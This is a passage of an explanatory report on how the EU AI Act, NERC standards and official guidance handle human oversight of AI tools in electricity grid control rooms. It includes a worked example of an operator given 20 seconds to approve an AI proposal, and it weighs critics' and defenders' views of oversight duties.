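The two examples of anomaly detection are hard to reconcile, because a person makes the decision in both. The draft also states that human involvement does not affect whether a use is high-risk, yet several of its exemptions depend on the software affecting the grid only through an operator.

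An advisory congestion tool such as TenneT's GridOptions would probably be exempt under the draft, because it most resembles the outage warning. But the European Commission justifies that exemption by arguing that a false warning does not cause an outage. A congestion tool recommends switching, and an operator who carries out a bad switching plan can trip a line, as E.ON's operators did in 2006 with a plan of their own. The clause about failures that endanger safety could therefore cover such a tool. The case for a high-risk classification is much stronger for an AI controller that switches reactors by itself to prevent dangerous voltages.

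GridOptions may fall under the Act even though its first version used search and optimisation instead of machine learning. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which made the July changes, lists "AI systems based on search and optimisation" among its categories of AI.

A supplier can claim an exemption for a listed use if the software performs only a narrow or preparatory task. Adding a step in which a person approves the output is not enough alone to qualify. The draft also tells companies to consider whether a backup system could prevent the harm. This is reasonable if the backup has its own meters, but much less so if it relies on the same faulty data.

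### What the person in charge must be able to do

Article 14 of the Act requires the provider, the company that develops a high-risk system, to design it so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the person overseeing it must be able to:

- understand what the system can and cannot do, and notice when it behaves abnormally;
- remain aware of automation bias;
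- interpret the output correctly;
- decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output;
- intervene, or stop the system with a button or similar procedure that brings it to a halt in a safe state.

Because a grid has no state that stays safe by itself, such a button is only useful with a suitable fallback.

Article 26 covers the deployer, the organisation that uses the system. The deployer must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. It must also follow the provider's instructions, monitor the system, keep its logs for at least six months, and suspend use if it has reason to think the system presents a risk to health or safety. It must ensure that any input data it controls is relevant, which on a grid would include the meter readings and network model. A grid company that develops a high-risk tool for its own control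 room has the duties of both provider and deployer.

The requirement to remain aware of automation bias is weak, since warnings about the bias have had little measurable effect in experiments. It is also hard to enforce because, as Laux and Ruschemeier point out, proving the bias occurred often requires knowing what the right decision would have been. That should be easier on a grid than in hiring, because engineers can rerun a switching decision in a simulator with corrected data. Laux and Ruschemeier also recount a warning from the European Parliament that a human in the loop is not always a feasible corrective and that people lose chances to practise their skills. The Act's final recitals on oversight omit this warning.

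For high-risk systems in electricity supply, the provider assesses its own compliance, and no outside body has to test whether operators catch errors. Article 14 of the EU AI Act also doesn't set a minimum time for a decision.

### Actions too fast for a person

Most protection relays fall outside the AI Act because they apply fixed rules that engineers wrote. If a company used AI to trip a line within a tenth of a second, nobody would have time to approve or veto the trip. If that system counted as high-risk, Article 14 would require oversight suited to its risks, autonomy and context, but would not require a person to approve every action.

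A person could decide when to arm such a device, pause it if it malfunctions, and return the line to service after a trip. The most sensible reading is that human oversight covers the device's operation over hours and days, while engineers control each trip through the device's settings and limits. But the Act also refers to disregarding an output "in any particular situation". If a court took this to include every trip, no device that acts in less than a second could comply, however safe it was.

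Courts have not had a chance to settle this, because the EU postponed the duties for Annex III systems from August 2026 to 2 December 2027. Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) notes that this date is fixed, whether or not technical standards are ready. Systems already in service by then are exempt unless their design changes significantly afterwards. Even without such changes, those intended for use by public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030. A high-risk tool that operators already use in 2026 could therefore stay outside these rules for years.

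Guidance is also incomplete. The Commission's draft covers only classification. According to Secure Privacy, a compliance software vendor, the Commission extended its consultation on the draft to 23 July 2026 and plans to adopt the final version by the end of the year. Bollard, King and colleagues (2026), in *High Risk AI System Guidance Published*, expect separate guidance on how to comply, and the amended Act provides for guidelines that cover Articles 14 and 26. Spain's AI supervisor, AESIA, has written its own guideline on human oversight, based on the Act's 2024 text.

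Companies must already take measures to support their staff's knowledge of AI, whether or not a tool is high-risk. Under the July amendments, they need not guarantee any particular level of knowledge.

### North American rules for operators

North American standards are based on the operator's job, whatever software the operator uses. NERC's standards became mandatory in the United States in 2007, after the 2003 blackout showed the limits of voluntary ones.

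NERC's *Transmission Operations* standard requires a grid company to act to keep its area reliable, directly or by instructing others. Power plants and distribution companies must follow those instructions unless they physically cannot or doing so would violate safety, equipment or legal requirements. The company must also give its operators authority to approve any planned outage or maintenance of their monitoring tools.

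NERC's standard on emergency operations requires a company's plan to include manual load shedding that operators can carry out quickly enough for the emergency. Article 14 does not address how quickly operators must be able to act. FirstEnergy's plan in 2003 would not have met NERC's requirement.

Operators must hold a NERC certificate for the kind of work they do. Their company must list the real-time tasks that affect reliability, train operators for them, and verify at least once that each operator can perform their assigned tasks. After adding or changing a task, the company has six months to verify that operators can perform it. If a new AI tool changed how operators relieve overloads, they could use it for months before anyone had to check that they could do the changed task. Companies responsible for the most critical operating limits must also provide emergency training with a simulator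 or similar technology.

Remedial action schemes act too fast for a person to approve each action, so the rules require human review before and after. A reliability coordinator reviews each scheme in advance, and planners must evaluate it again at least every five years, partly to check that it does not interfere with other schemes. If a scheme operates, or fails to operate when it should, its owner normally has 120 days to take part in an analysis of what happened. This arrangement suits schemes with fixed logic, but if a company retrained a machine-learning scheme every month, each new version might count as a functional change that needs another review.

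None of these standards mentions AI, and NERC does not appear to have a binding standard for it. NERC's 2024 white paper, which warned about approval by habit, is advisory. An AI tool is therefore subject to whatever rules already apply to the task it performs. This prevents a company from escaping its duties by calling a product something other than AI. But a company can have fully certified operators without ever measuring how often they accept a wrong recommendation.

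### Official advice and audits

In December 2025, the US and Australian cyber agencies and several partners published *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology*. Operational technology means the computers that monitor and control physical equipment, such as a power grid's. The agencies advise companies to consider first whether they need AI for the task, then to test it, keep people responsible for safety, and design the AI so that its failure does not disrupt critical operations. They also strongly advise against letting large language models, the technology behind chatbots, make safety decisions in such systems.

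The guidance is voluntary, but it covers more grid software than the EU's high-risk rules because it doesn't exempt tools that only advise. Its advice on fallbacks is also more useful to a control room than a general call for a human in the loop, since a person who rejects the AI's answer needs another way to run the equipment.

Audits can also examine oversight, as in New York's 2026 audit of utilities' use of AI. An audit can show whether oversight works only if it covers results as well as policies. An auditor could request the share of deliberately faulty recommendations that operators caught in the past year, and the date when each shift last ran the grid without the tool. If a company has no such records, it does not know whether its oversight works.

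### Who takes the blame

Critics argue that a duty of human oversight can make matters worse, a problem Madeleine Clare Elish described in *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019). A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. Elish argues that the person nearest to an automated system can similarly absorb the blame when it fails, even if they had little control, and so protect the technology and the company behind it.

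In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Ben Green examines 41 such policies. He finds that people are mostly unable to provide the oversight the policies require, so the policies make flawed software look acceptable. He would require an institution to justify its use of an algorithm and to show evidence that the planned oversight works before relying on it. The IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, also reports doubts about human judgement in its article *EU AI Act shines light on human oversight needs*, partly because it isn't always clear how a model reached its result.

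Defenders reply that without such a duty, companies would have less reason to build a stop button, train anyone to use it or give that person authority. NERC's order to FirstEnergy after the 2003 blackout offers some support for this, since it gave the company's operators a fast way to cut load.

The formal penalties also fall on companies. Under the AI Act, a provider or deployer that breaches its oversight duties can be fined up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide turnover (for a large company, whichever is higher). After the Florida blackout of 2008, Florida Power & Light agreed to a $25 million penalty, although one of its engineers had gone against company practice by disabling the protection.

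So the critics' argument is weaker about who pays the fine than about what happens inside a company and in public. A company that pays the fine can still discipline the employee whose name is in the approval log, and it can publicly blame human error, as E.ON did after the 2006 blackout.

### Twenty seconds to approve

Suppose a line trips and the load on its neighbour jumps from 80% to 150% of its rating. With the 15-minute time constant used earlier, the neighbour reaches its limit in 3 minutes and 48 seconds. An AI tool takes 28 seconds to detect the problem and propose lower output at a power plant. The plant needs three minutes to respond, so the operator has 20 seconds to approve the proposal. These times are illustrative, and the table assumes that Article 14 applies.

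| Requirement | How the company could comply on paper | What the operator can do in 20 seconds |
|---|---|---|
| Understand the tool | Training before the shift | Remember a known weakness, if it is relevant |
| Remain aware of automation bias | A warning on the screen | Feel suspicious, with little time to check |
| Interpret the output | A short explanation | Read it and look at one or two line flows |
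| Disregard the output | A reject button | Reject it, perhaps without an alternative |
| Stop the tool | A pause switch | Pause it, which leaves the overload in place |

The operator here has 20 seconds, but a proper review took two minutes in the earlier example. Meters that report every two to six seconds would supply three to ten new readings in that time, but the operator would not have time to call a substation to verify them. If the operator's catch rate fell from 70% to 10% and the other numbers in the earlier veto calculation stayed the same, the check would be worthwhile only if a wrong action did at least about 200 times as much harm as a false veto.

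If the company adds only the approval button, the critics are right. The operator has the authority to refuse a proposal and can be blamed for approving it, but has almost no way to tell a good proposal from a bad one. North American rules would not necessarily prevent this, because an operator could be certified, trained and fully authorised to act and still have only 20 seconds to decide.

The defenders' argument holds if the duty makes the company change the design. For example, the company could prepare a load-shedding order that takes effect within one minute. An operator who rejected the AI's proposal could then give that order as late as 2 minutes and 48 seconds after the trip, or 2 minutes and 20 seconds after the proposal appeared. The operator could use most of that time to investigate, though at the risk of cutting off customers unnecessarily. The company could also turn the plant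 reduction into a pre-approved rule, like the one described earlier.

Article 14 requires that people can "effectively" oversee a system, which gives a regulator grounds to insist on such changes, but the word could also come to require only that the screen has the right controls. A regulator could find out whether oversight is effective in a particular control room by having operators review faulty proposals under the same 20-second limit. If the operators missed most of the faulty proposals, the company should not be allowed to count their approval as a safeguard, and responsibility for a wrong action should rest mainly with the people who chose the time limit.
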